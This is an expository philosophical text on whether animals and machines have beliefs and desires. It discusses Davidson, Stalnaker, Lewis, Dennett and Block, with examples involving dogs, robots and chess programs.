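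Other networks may contain something closer to Fodor's parts. Chalmers describes 2024 work in which Feng and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read a network's activity. One detected names, another detected countries, and a third detected which name the network had tied to which country, so the researchers could read off that Greg lives in Italy. If the activity for "Greg" stays the same when the network ties it to France instead, the network has at least role-filler independence, one of the six properties in *The best game in town*. Nobody designed the network to have an inner code, and Chalmers could ascribe the belief about Greg whether or not it has one.

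## The view that only language users have beliefs and desires

The American philosopher Donald Davidson also tied belief to language, but he meant the public language people use to talk to one another, not an inner code like Fodor's, which could run in a dog that never learns a word. He argued this in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and again in *Rational Animals* (1982). In the later essay, he uses "thought" for every propositional attitude, including wanting and fearing. He holds that a creature has thoughts only if it can express many of them and interpret what others say.

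The view is closely connected with Davidson's work on interpreting a stranger's speech from scratch. *Can There Be Thought Without Words?* (Couto, 2022) illustrates the method with a speaker of an unknown language who points at a rabbit and says "Gavagai". An interpreter who takes the word to mean "rabbit" is also taking the speaker to believe that a rabbit is there, so she has to work out his meanings and beliefs together. With a dog, she has behaviour to observe but no words to interpret.

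Davidson's case runs as follows.

1. A creature that wants, hopes or fears anything must have some beliefs.
2. A believer thinks of a thing under some description, so a report of the belief may become false if we swap in another description of the same thing.
3. To have one belief, a creature must have many others, most of them true.
4. To have beliefs at all, it must have the concept of belief, which means grasping that what it believes could be false.
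5. Only a creature that communicates in language can grasp this.
6. So a creature without language has no beliefs, and therefore no wants, hopes or fears.

Davidson says that the considerations in steps 2 and 3 "point in the direction of language" but don't prove that thought needs it. Any proof has to come from steps 4 and 5, and he puts the word "argument" in quotation marks when he introduces them.

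### Neither silent speech nor useless talk

Davidson's conclusion about animals resembles the one that followed from Plato's definition of opinion, but he doesn't treat thought as silent speech. He denies that thinking reduces to the use of language, and he sees no reason to say that we can't think what we can't put into words. A particular thought doesn't need a sentence that expresses it, and people needn't be aware of everything they believe. Davidson claims only that they couldn't believe anything if they had no language at all. (He adds that this is no reason to treat animals less kindly.)

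Davidson also grants that we explain and sometimes predict what animals do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. This works almost as well for dogs and frogs as for people, and we have no general alternative. He thinks this justifies the practice but doesn't show that the animals have beliefs. He imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles watching one chase an aeroplane. The observer may have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes it can do so by turning as it does. The observer would be justified in saying this, but wrong. Davidson's better explanation is that the people who built the missile wanted to destroy aeroplanes.

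The example shows that someone can have good grounds for a false ascription, but it doesn't show that ascriptions to dogs are false. A dog has no designers. Davidson concedes that we often have no better way to explain what an animal does, and that most animals behave far more like people than a missile does. So he needs a condition for having beliefs that every creature without language fails to meet.

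### The oak and the oldest tree in sight

In Malcolm's full version of the story, the cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak, so people watching say it thinks the cat went up that oak. Davidson adds that the oak is the oldest tree in sight. He asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and finds it hard to make sense of the question.

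The same question makes sense about a neighbour who also missed the swerve. She may believe that the cat went up the oak but not that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she thinks the maple is older. The oak is in fact the oldest tree in sight, but swapping one description for the other turns a true report of her belief into a false one. Davidson treats this as a mark of propositional attitudes. He doubts that a report about the dog ascribes an attitude to it if we can't say which swaps would keep the report true.

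Davidson claimed only that without speech we lack the evidence for the fine distinctions we draw between thoughts. Wright (1978), in a review that discusses *Thought and Talk*, thinks the point goes further. Wright considers a dog whose master is also the president of the bank. If nothing can justify saying that the dog believes its master is home, rather than that the president of the bank is home, Wright doubts that the dog's behaviour gives any sense to whichever ascription we choose.

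But behaviour can justify some of these preferences. Suppose the bank replaces its president. The dog will go on greeting the same man at the door and will bark at his successor, so "its master" fits what the dog responds to better than "the president of the bank" does. Similarly, if cutting down a hedge revealed an even older tree, the dog would presumably keep barking at the oak. Such tests show that some descriptions fit the dog better than others, though they wouldn't decide between descriptions such as "the tree the cat ran to" and "the thing that smells of cat". Davidson could also say that they show only what the dog can tell apart, which is less than what it believes.

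David Armstrong replied, in a passage that *Do Animals have beliefs* quotes, that we needn't know how the dog thinks of the tree. In 1973 he proposed that we use our own words to pick out what an animal's belief is about, without claiming to give the belief's exact content. On this proposal, "The dog believes that its master is at the door" means that the dog has three concepts of its own. One picks out the man we call its master, another picks out what we call the door, and the last applies to much the same pairs of things as our word "at". If the master is the president of the bank, we can replace "its master" with "the president of the bank" and the sentence stays true, because neither phrase is supposed to be the dog's. Armstrong thought it might take animal psychologists generations to discover the dog's own concepts.

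Davidson considers a similar wording, "The dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it". He answers that the dog would still have to think of the oak under some description, and he asks what that description could be. Armstrong would agree that there must be one, but he thinks we can't name it because we don't know enough about dogs.

Stich objects that no way of reporting beliefs in English is as loose as Armstrong needs. Suppose Jones believes that the chairman of his department will audit his class. Suppose also that the people who will audit it happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Stich admits this objection is superficial, because Armstrong could introduce a new verb, "believes*", that works as he wants.

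### Bones, trees and the beliefs around them

Stich's more serious objection is that no amount of research on the dog would give us the right sentence to put after "Fido believes that". Even if psychologists found out exactly which shapes, textures and organic molecules make Fido behave as he does around bones, Stich still wouldn't say that Fido believes there is a bone in front of him, because Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and nobody could explain to him the difference between a real bone and a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. Saying that Fido believes there is an object with those molecules in front of him would be even worse, since nobody could believe that without knowing some chemistry.

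Davidson makes much the same point about trees. A creature that believes something about a tree needs many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list, but unless the creature has a good number of such beliefs, we have no reason to say that its belief is about a tree. When we ask which of them a dog has, we soon come to some that we have no idea how to test for. Davidson requires the surrounding beliefs to be mostly true, while Stich requires the believer to share them with us. In Stich's view, someone who lacks our beliefs about bones is as hard to describe as someone who has false ones.

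Stich says that our ordinary notion of belief combines two features found together in the people around us. A belief has characteristic causes and effects, and it has a content that we can state in a sentence. Fido's states probably have the first feature about as fully as ours do, but lack the second. Stich doesn't conclude from this that animals have no beliefs.

If we count Fido's states as beliefs, we have to accept beliefs whose content nobody can state, and it is unclear when these would be true or what would make an inference from them rational. If we don't count them, we would also have to deny beliefs to a scientist of the distant future whose theories are radically unlike ours. Whether a creature had beliefs would then depend on how much it resembled us, and Stich thinks no serious science of behaviour could use such a distinction. He concludes that the ordinary notion of belief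 doesn't settle whether animals have beliefs, and he adapts his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

The example of the future scientist gives us a good reason not to treat our lack of words as a fact about the dog. Davidson could reply that we might learn the scientist's language, whereas Fido has none to learn. But that reply assumes that language is what matters, which the examples of the oak and the bone were supposed to support.

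In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts that a creature acts for its own reasons only if those reasons cohere and it can make mistakes. She denies that this requires full conceptual abilities. In her view, animals can have "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for acting that work only in a particular context. A monkey might reason well about rank within its troop, for instance, but be unable to apply the same pattern of inference to anything else.

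The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock also does not go as far as Davidson. Couto describes a debate in which some philosophers hold that creatures without language have no thoughts, and others that such creatures' thoughts differ from ours at most in degree. An intermediate position is that they have thoughts of a different kind from those of adult humans. Glock argued in 2000 that Davidson's own reflections point towards a version of this position, on which animals have simple thoughts.

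Murphy's course notes on *Rational Animals* mention a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein that fits this position well. Wittgenstein said that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. Cowering shows the first expectation, but it is hard to think of anything a dog could do to show the second. So steps 2 and 3 may limit what a dog can believe without showing that it believes nothing.

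### Surprise and the concept of belief

To show that creatures without language have no beliefs, rather than just a few, Davidson needs the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. He argues that to be surprised, he must be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and not merely lose the belief. He therefore has a belief about his earlier belief, that it was false. Davidson holds that any creature with the stock of beliefs that a single belief requires must be open to surprises of this kind.

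He discusses Arthur, an imaginary creature from another planet whom the philosopher Donald Weiss introduced as a counterexample. Arthur has no language and lives alone on earth, where people watch him through one-way glass. One day he heats a new kind of metal and tries to hammer it into shape, but the heat has not softened it. He paces, then sits and stares ahead for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and succeeds. Weiss says we would have strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs.

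Davidson objects that Weiss's description assumes what it should prove, but he agrees that if Arthur was surprised, Arthur had beliefs and thoughts about those beliefs. So he accepts that behaviour other than speech could in principle be evidence of belief. But Arthur has never talked to anyone, so to keep step 5 Davidson must deny that Arthur was surprised, however long Arthur sat there.

In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Roskies argues that Davidson's case seems convincing because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between steps 4 and 5. She distinguishes three senses of the phrase.

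| Sense | Must a believer have it? (4) | Does having it take language? (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: understanding that others can have false beliefs | No, since children of two and three talk about what they think and want but usually fail tests of this until about four | Perhaps, though one experiment suggests that infants have it before they can speak |
| Intermediate: ascribing mental states to oneself or others | Davidson gives no good argument that a believer must | Not for states such as seeing or knowing; the evidence about belief is less clear |
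| Weak: grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly yes | No, since infants and monkeys react when their expectations fail |

Roskies adds that the philosopher Kristin Andrews made a related objection in 2002, citing autistic people as counterexamples to Davidson's view. This is presumably because some autistic people speak and plainly have beliefs but fail tests of whether they understand that beliefs can be false.

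For the weak sense, Roskies relies on experiments that time how long infants look at something. In 1992, Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then did the same with another toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys tested with the same method also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. For the intermediate sense, Roskies cites a paper from 2000 in which Hare and colleagues found that low-ranking chimpanzees go for food near a dominant male only when he can't see it.

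Davidson could say that looking longer isn't surprise in his sense. Roskies suggests that an infant need only compare an image of what is behind the screen with what it sees, and trust its eyes over the image. A lift controller can do something similar. It predicts that the lift will reach the third floor in nine seconds, and sounds a buzzer if the sensor there hasn't detected it by then. The controller acts on the sensor's reading rather than the prediction, but few people would say it thinks its earlier belief was false.

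So the infants may show less than Davidson asked for, but then he needs to explain why a believer must have more than they do. He can't appeal to the strong sense without denying beliefs to three-year-olds who say "I think the ball is under the bed". According to Couto, he later seems to have dropped the argument from surprise and relied on the concept of belief alone.

### Why it should take two

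Step 5 depends on an analogy with surveying. Someone who can't move can tell which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is. If she can walk, she can work out the distance. Suppose the tree is due north of her, and after she walks 100 metres east it is to the north-west. Then it must be 100 metres north of where she started. Davidson thinks a second creature gives us the idea of objective truth, much as a second viewpoint gives the surveyor the distance. Both creatures respond to the tree, and by talking to each other they come to treat it as one object in a world they share, and as something either of them could be wrong about.

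Murphy's notes explain the idea with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. Each learns to climb when it hears the other scream. One day a lion appears in poor light, and one monkey reacts as if the lion were a gazelle. The other monkey now sees an example of a mistake. A monkey on its own could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but it would never be in a position to think it had been wrong.

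These monkeys have no language, however, and Roskies objects that such a triangle doesn't obviously require speech rather than some other joint activity. She also argues that a partner's reactions can help a creature only if the creature already sees the partner as part of the external world. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds that at least one way of appealing to triangulation gives "minimal help" with the problem it is supposed to solve.

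Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and adults appear to correct them. Couto replies on Davidson's behalf that we can't tell whether the young monkeys recognise an error or merely adapt their behaviour. Davidson himself wrote in 1997 that correcting behaviour doesn't in itself teach anyone that the behaviour is incorrect, and he compared toilet training a child or a dog to "fixing a bathtub so it will not overflow". But adults also correct a child's first words. If correction isn't enough, something else must happen while the child learns to talk, and the comparison with surveying doesn't explain what it is.

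Davidson knew this step was incomplete. He had to show that people can grasp the difference between belief and truth only by sharing the idea of truth with others, and he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He added that he had no idea how else anyone could acquire that idea.

### Whether Davidson denied that animals think

Couto takes this admission as evidence for a milder reading. She thinks Davidson never meant to argue that creatures without language have no thoughts, only that we can never confirm that they do, because countless sets of beliefs would explain their behaviour equally well. She quotes his remark about monkeys whose cries at danger we can explain without ascribing beliefs to them: "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs".

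Other passages in *Rational Animals* don't fit this reading. Davidson's stated thesis there is that a creature can't have a thought unless it has a language, and he ends by saying that only those who communicate in language are rational. In a note he says that in both the essay and earlier lectures titled "Why Animals Can't Think", he argued that only creatures with language can think. Couto is probably right about how little Davidson's arguments establish, but Davidson seems to have believed more than that.

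Couto also discusses a difficulty for the sceptical reading. In an example of Davidson's, a woman pulls on both ends of a string. She might be trying to find out which hand will win, and then someone tells us that she just wants to break the string. But we have to interpret what people say as well, and more than one interpretation can fit their words. If this uncertainty is a reason to doubt that dogs have beliefs, it seems to be a reason to doubt that people have them too. Couto replies that Davidson was concerned with how we interpret behaviour, not with beliefs as objects inside a head, but she concedes that this may not resolve the difficulty.

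If Davidson's strong thesis is right, an owner who says that her dog thinks the cat is up the oak is saying something useful but false. On Couto's reading, her statement is useful, but nobody can confirm that it is literally true.

### A machine without language

Most of Davidson's steps apply to a machine that uses no language, such as a chess program that outputs only moves. He holds that having one belief requires having many others, which excludes McCarthy's thermostat. The chess program comes closer to meeting this requirement because it keeps track of many connected facts about a position. But it has no information about chess sets or opponents, so its case is much like that of Fido and his bone.

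The point about swapping descriptions is weaker for a machine, because we can read its program. A programmer could check whether the program identifies a piece as the queen or as whatever stands on a certain square, which nobody can yet do with a dog's idea of an oak. Davidson would not have accepted this as evidence of belief. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he thought knowing a computer's program was like knowing an animal's neurophysiology. In his view, even if information and goals "can be represented in the system", that doesn't entitle us to say the system has them.

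His explanation of the missile applies to many machines, since we can often explain what they do by what their designers wanted. It doesn't apply to the chess program in Dennett's example, because nobody wanted the program to bring its queen out early.

Davidson's requirement that a believer have the concept of belief also extends to machines, as does the dispute about what having that concept involves. A chess program that predicts its opponent's reply and recalculates when a different one arrives can detect that its prediction has failed. That may count as surprise in the weak sense, but not in Davidson's. If he is right that the concept of belief comes only from communicating in language, the program has no beliefs, however well it plays.

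Alan Turing proposed that a computer thinks if an interrogator can't tell its answers from a person's. Cavell reports Davidson's objection that this test shows whether the computer has the syntax of a language right, but not whether it means anything by its words. To find that out, an interpreter would have to see what in the world they share causes the computer's answers, and the computer would need a history of dealing with people and things.

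## Whether the sentence after "that" must match a sentence in the system

When someone says that a dog thinks the cat is up the tree, the sentence after "thinks" is in the speaker's own language. McCarthy treated that language as the observer's choice. On Fodor's theory, a belief that takes part in the dog's thinking needs its own sentence in an inner code. If the speaker's report is true only when something in the dog has the same form as the speaker's sentence, then even a casual remark about a dog is a claim about how its brain stores information.

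### What Lois Lane believes

The simplest way to make the form matter is to treat a belief as a relation between a believer and a sentence. On one version of this theory, the word "that" works like quotation marks, so "Pia believes that the moon is round" relates Pia to the sentence "The moon is round".

The sentence theory gives an easy answer to a puzzle of Frege's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains the puzzle with Lois Lane, who admires Superman and works with Clark Kent without realising that they are the same man. We would ordinarily accept "Lois believes that Superman is strong" and reject "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong". But if her belief were a relation to that man and to strength, both reports would be true. She also believes that Clark Kent is not strong, so on that view she would be contradicting herself, though she is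 only badly informed, not irrational. On the sentence theory, she doesn't contradict herself, because the sentence she accepts, "Superman is strong", is different from the one she rejects, "Clark Kent is strong".

Frege held that each name expresses a way of thinking of the man, and that a report of what Lois believes depends on these ways of thinking. They needn't be words, so his solution doesn't require sentences in the believer. A dog might greet its master at the door but bark at him whenever he comes home in a motorcycle helmet. We could say it thinks its master is harmless and the man in the helmet is dangerous. The dog has two ways of recognising one man, and we can make sense of this without supposing that it has two names for him.

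People also report beliefs in words that the believer would never use. Bob Smith may truly say, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics," although Alice would use "I" only for herself. Jane may point at Clark Kent and say that Lois believes he is strong, without expecting Lois to think of him as the man Jane is pointing at. Someone may also say that many people believe Bob Smith will solve the problem without knowing how each of them thinks of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents such cases as problems for Frege, but they are at least as awkward for the sentence theory, because its defenders have to explain which of Alice's sentences matches one that contains Bob's "I".

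### Stalnaker's two pictures of thought

In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (1990), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses "the linguistic picture" for theories that explain thought by comparing it to language. Some of them treat thinking as inner speech, while others say that inner states are structured like sentences. Stalnaker prefers a pragmatic picture, which he had contrasted with the linguistic one in *Inquiry* (1984). On the pragmatic picture, beliefs and desires are states that guide action, and two agents can have the same belief even if they represent it in radically different forms.

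Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other in *Inquiry*, which Stanley quotes in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. Someone who desires that p is inclined to do things that "would tend to bring it about that p" if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes that p is inclined to do things that would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true.

Suppose a traveller runs to platform 2, but her train leaves from platform 5. She won't catch it, but she might have if it had left from platform 2. So her run fits a desire to catch the train and a belief that it leaves from platform 2. Neither definition requires her to have a sentence in her head, or to have thought anything in particular as she ran.

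The definitions also allow a perverse reading, on which the traveller wants to miss the train and correctly believes that it leaves from platform 5. Stalnaker can exclude this reading because he adds a causal condition. To believe that p, one must be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one would be in only if p, and because of p or something that entails p. An out-of-date departure board put the traveller in her state. If the board had been working properly, she would have been in that state only if the train left from platform 2, so she believes it leaves from platform 2. A tree has no beliefs about its age, even though its rings indicate it, because the rings don't guide the tree in satisfying any wants.

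Stalnaker argues against a required match with the example of Angus, who seems to believe that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. When he was happy to visit either city from Edinburgh and wanted the shorter trip, he went to Liverpool. He also says yes when asked whether he believes it. Suppose we then learn that he answers such questions by consulting a mental map, or that he stores the information in an inner code structured quite unlike English. Stalnaker thinks it would be absurd to conclude that Angus didn't have the belief after all. If belief reports were about the form of what is in the head, they would be "far more speculative" than they seem to be, and people would know much less about their own beliefs.

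A defender of the sentence theory could say that Angus forms the matching inner sentence when he hears the question. Stalnaker replies that Angus has to take in the structure of the English question, but this is information about a sentence. Angus may still store the information about the cities in some other form.

None of this counts against Fodor's claim that there is an inner code. Stalnaker allows that there may be good evidence that people store some information in such a code. He objects to the further claim that an ordinary report of a belief describes how the believer stores it.

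One could also require a match with the sentences a believer would be willing to assert, whatever is going on in her head. Stalnaker finds this more promising, but it implies that only speakers have beliefs, as Davidson thought. He objects by imagining solitary Martians who hatch long after their only parent has died and never meet another of their kind. They observe, calculate and experiment, and they have such good memories that they never write anything down. A Davidsonian can deny that they have beliefs. Stalnaker answers that even if we call their states "schmeliefs", we still have to explain how those states carry information and guide what the Martians do. He adds that people have unconscious beliefs and take things for granted without noticing, so they too have attitudes they are in no position to express.

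### Eight situations and many sentences

Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible situations in which the belief is true. The set contains no words, and different sentences can pick out the same set, just as "the capital of France" and "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" both pick out Paris.

Suppose a robot in a field needs to reach its charging dock. Only three facts matter. The gate is open or shut, the path is dry or flooded, and the dock is free or occupied. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. The robot's camera has registered an open gate and its moisture sensor has registered a dry path, but the robot has no information about the dock.

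| Situation | Gate | Path | Dock | After the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | dry | free | still possible |
| 2 | open | dry | occupied | still possible |
| 3 | open | flooded | free | ruled out |
| 4 | open | flooded | occupied | ruled out |
| 5 | shut | dry | free | ruled out |
| 6 | shut | dry | occupied | ruled out |
| 7 | shut | flooded | free | ruled out |
| 8 | shut | flooded | occupied | ruled out |

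An observer could report what the robot believes with any of these sentences.

- The gate is open and the path is dry.
- It is false that the gate is shut or the path is flooded.
- The path is dry, and if the path is dry, the gate is open.
- Either the gate is open, the path is dry and the dock is free, or the gate is open, the path is dry and the dock is occupied.

The four sentences differ in length and grammar, and only some contain "if" or "or" or mention the dock. But each is true in situations 1 and 2 and false in the other six. The robot sets off along the path at once, goes through the gate without waiting, and slows down at the end in case another robot is in the dock. Because the sentences are true in exactly the same situations, an action that would serve the robot's goal if one of them were true would serve it equally well if any of the others were. So by Stalnaker's definition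 of belief, the robot's behaviour fits all four sentences or none.

The eight situations form 2⁸ = 256 sets, one of which is empty, so the robot can have at most 255 different consistent belief states about the three facts. The number of English sentences about those facts has no limit, since one can always add "and the dock is free or it isn't".

An engineer who opened the robot might find two switches, one for the gate and one for the path. She might instead find eight memory cells, six of them set to zero, or a formula with "if" in it. The format could slightly affect what the robot does. If the robot had to work through a formula as long as the last sentence on the list, it might start a moment later. Differences in speed and error could support a theory of an inner code. But someone who says that the robot thinks the gate is open and the path is dry hasn't said anything about the format,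 so none of these discoveries would make that person wrong.

Some machines do contain a matching sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that stores the agent's observations and goals as English sentences. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it met every resident to invite them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard the stored sentence as the best candidate for the agent's desire. But on Stalnaker's definition, the sentence counts as a desire because of what it leads the agent to do, so the same sentence in a file that the program never opened wouldn't be a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also point out that, on a view like Stalnaker's, a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs without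 any such sentences, if it responded to changes around it in ways that helped it reach its goals.

### Maps

The robot could also have a map. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, called belief a map by which we steer, and David Lewis's *Reduction of Mind* (1994) uses the comparison to show how a mind might represent things without having separate beliefs. Suppose a piece of paper represents, among other things, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. (Both are suburbs of Melbourne.) If the paper is covered in writing, you may be able to tear out a scrap that represents only this. If it is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show their shared border, the street that runs along it, and something of their size and shape.

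Lewis says that if minds work like maps in this respect, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the mumps, which is a single condition with a plural name. He thinks everyday psychology leaves open whether minds are like this. On Fodor's theory, the plural would be genuine, because each belief would be a separate sentence in the belief box.

A map of the robot's field might mark the gate, the dock, a ditch, a shed and a well. For each of the ten pairs, the map shows which thing is further north, which is further east, and how far apart they are, so ten coordinates give thirty facts. If an engineer moves the dock's mark to correct its distance from the gate, she will almost always change its distance from something else as well. If the facts were stored as a list of thirty sentences, she could correct one and leave the others as they were, though the list might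 then describe a field that couldn't exist.

So "because it believes" works differently for a robot that uses a map than Fodor supposed. An observer can still say that the robot turned left because it believes the dock is north of the gate. But according to Lewis, she would have to mean that it turned left because it has a whole system of belief on which, among other things, the dock is north of the gate. She couldn't assume that this one belief caused the turn on its own. Fodor would count this as a serious loss. But an engineer could still find out which region of the map the robot had used, and most explanations of this sort may need no more than that.

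Blumson argues in *Mental Maps* that maps have the same kind of structure as language, since both build complex representations from parts by rules that can be applied repeatedly. Blumson is answering philosophers who use maps for a different purpose, as a counterexample to Fodor's argument that systematic thought needs a language-like code. If Blumson is right, a map-like mind may be closer to an inner code than Lewis's scraps of paper suggest. The observer's sentence still needn't match anything on the map, since no separate part of the map represents only that the dock is north of the gate.

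A single map can't easily represent the belief that the dock is either beside the shed or beside the well, though the robot could keep two maps and treat both as possible. A set of situations can represent that belief directly.

### Numbers and sentences as measures

Two thermometers in the same room read 15 °C and 59 °F. There is no number in the room, but people use numbers to label temperatures because some relations between numbers match relations between temperatures. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is as large as a rise from 20 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. Other features of the numbers don't match anything in the room. For example, 59 is prime and 15 isn't, and 20 is twice 10, although the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

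Robert Matthews, in *The Measure of Mind*, develops the view that people use sentences in a similar way to measure states of mind. A state is a belief because of what it makes the believer apt to think and do, and we identify it by giving it a place in a system of sentences. The state need not have a subject and a verb because the sentence does, just as a room's warmth need not be prime because the number that measures it is.

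The comparison doesn't settle which features of the sentences carry over. Logical relations seem to, at least in simple cases. If "The gate is open and the path is dry" correctly describes the robot's state, so does "The gate is open". Fodor could claim that grammatical structure carries over as well. Someone might discover that brain states have parts that correspond to words, just as physicists discovered that there is a lowest possible temperature and that ratios between the numbers have a physical meaning on a scale that starts there.

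*The Measure of Mind* gives only one version of this idea. According to *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), philosophers including Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson began to argue for it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Dennett and Davidson disagreed about whether dogs have beliefs, so the comparison evidently doesn't determine which creatures have a state of mind to measure.

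Green (1999) objects in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* that if ascribing attitudes is like measuring, then anyone who stands in a relation to a proposition does so only because of the system we have chosen, and the same is true of belief and desire themselves. A defender of the comparison can reply that the figure of 15 depends on the Celsius scale, but the warmth of the room doesn't. That reply works if we can identify a creature's state independently of our sentences, as we can now do for heat. We can do this for the robot by looking at its switches, but nobody can yet do it for a dog.

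### Believing everything that follows

A well-known problem with treating content as a set of situations is that all necessary truths have the same content, because each holds in every possible situation. As Stanley puts it, there would then be only one mathematical truth, and everyone would know it, since everyone knows that 0 = 0. But someone can believe that seventeen is prime without believing that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

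The consequence extends to ordinary facts. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, gives a short derivation.

1. Suppose that Q follows from P. Then "P" and "P and Q" are true in exactly the same situations.
2. They therefore have the same content, and anyone who believes P believes P and Q.
3. Anyone who believes P and Q believes Q, so anyone who believes P believes Q.

Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. McCarthy avoided it by requiring only that a machine believe the more obvious consequences of some of its beliefs. A store of sentences also avoids the problem, because it can contain a sentence without containing everything that follows from it.

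Stalnaker replies that a person who seems not to know a necessary truth lacks information about how words or other symbols represent things. This is easy to accept when someone doesn't know that woodchucks are groundhogs, because they lack only the fact that the two words name one animal. For arithmetic, Stalnaker imagines English speakers who count in eights, so that their word "ten" means eight. A child among them says that twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred. In our terms, she has said that 22 × 64 = 1,408. But it would be odd to report that she believes this, since she got her answer just by adding two zeros, as we would. He suggests that such beliefs are partly about notation.

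The same approach can explain Lois Lane's error without attributing an inner sentence to her. Her beliefs leave open situations in which the man she calls "Superman" and the man she calls "Clark Kent" are different people. When she learns that they are one man, she rules these situations out. Her discovery is partly about names, but also about who works in her office.

Chess is harder to explain this way. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes making a bad move without seeing that it let the opponent force checkmate in two moves. A friend could explain afterwards that the bishop can go here, that this leaves two replies, and that each allows mate. None of this would be new to Schwarz, who knew how the pieces move and where they stood, and understood the words. Schwarz had all the information but hadn't put it together in time to use it.

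Stalnaker also has an answer of this kind, which the thesis *In Defence of Logical Omniscience* describes as two complementary theories. One is about symbols. According to the other, a person who makes a deduction is integrating separate dispositions to act. Other philosophers similarly divide a mind into fragments, each with its own set of situations. Schwarz considers this promising but too crude. A player can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and the models of fragments that Schwarz knows of don't explain the difference.

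Systems without language can have this problem too. Stalnaker says that a Martian who never communicates may have worked out that seventeen is prime but not yet have proved the theorem about triangles. A chess program is a real example. The rules and board position it stores may imply that White can force mate in six moves, but if it looks only three moves ahead, it won't play as if it had this information. If we treat everything it stores as a single set of situations, we have to say that it believes there is a forced mate. But by Stalnaker's definition of belief in terms of action, it doesn't believe this, because it isn't disposed to play the winning move. The theory about symbols is of little help here. Stalnaker allows that a believer can be ignorant of what its own inner representations mean, but this program doesn't represent its own representations, so it can't be wrong about what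 they mean.

This problem doesn't arise for the robot in the field. It has information about two facts, and every consequence relevant to its behavior already shows in how it sets off. A dog is an intermediate case. Nobody thinks a dog knows theorems, so the difficulty about mathematics hardly arises. But a dog may have learned on one walk that a lane leads to the river, and on another that the lane starts behind its house, without ever setting off for the river by itself. If we described what it has learned with a single set of situations, we would have to say that it knows the way.

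This gives some reason to think that a system stores its information in separate pieces, but the pieces don't have to be sentences. For example, a walker may own two maps that meet at a bridge without noticing that the path on one continues on the other.

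## Whether successful prediction is enough or the inner workings matter

Two of the robots in the field would use up to 80 units of charge to reach the dock, but one calculates what a trip is worth and the other reads the answer from a stored table. Someone who only watched their journeys couldn't tell them apart. If a report of what a robot wants needn't match any sentence inside the robot, perhaps nothing inside the robot matters, as long as the report predicts what it will do.

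Dennett comes close to this position. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) discusses two robots that Dennett imagined as copies of a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes resemble Mary's as closely as you like. Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions, though her delays and errors may differ from Mary's. If Mary wants to catch a bus, we can predict the actions of either robot equally well by saying that it wants to catch the bus too. On Stich's reading, when Dennett says what Sally wants, he claims nothing about her design except that something in her produces behaviour the intentional stance can predict.

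Sally at least has a program that works out what to do. A machine that works out nothing is a harder test for Dennett.

### The Aunt Bertha machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that takes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge types remarks and the machine has to type sensible replies. A large team of programmers has listed every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To give the machine a definite personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

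The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", where intelligence means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the list. He concludes that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them thinks. This view, which he calls psychologism, makes intelligence depend partly on the processing behind the behaviour.

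A critic could object that this changes the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. Block replies that our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. People who find this out stop giving Jones credit for the moves.

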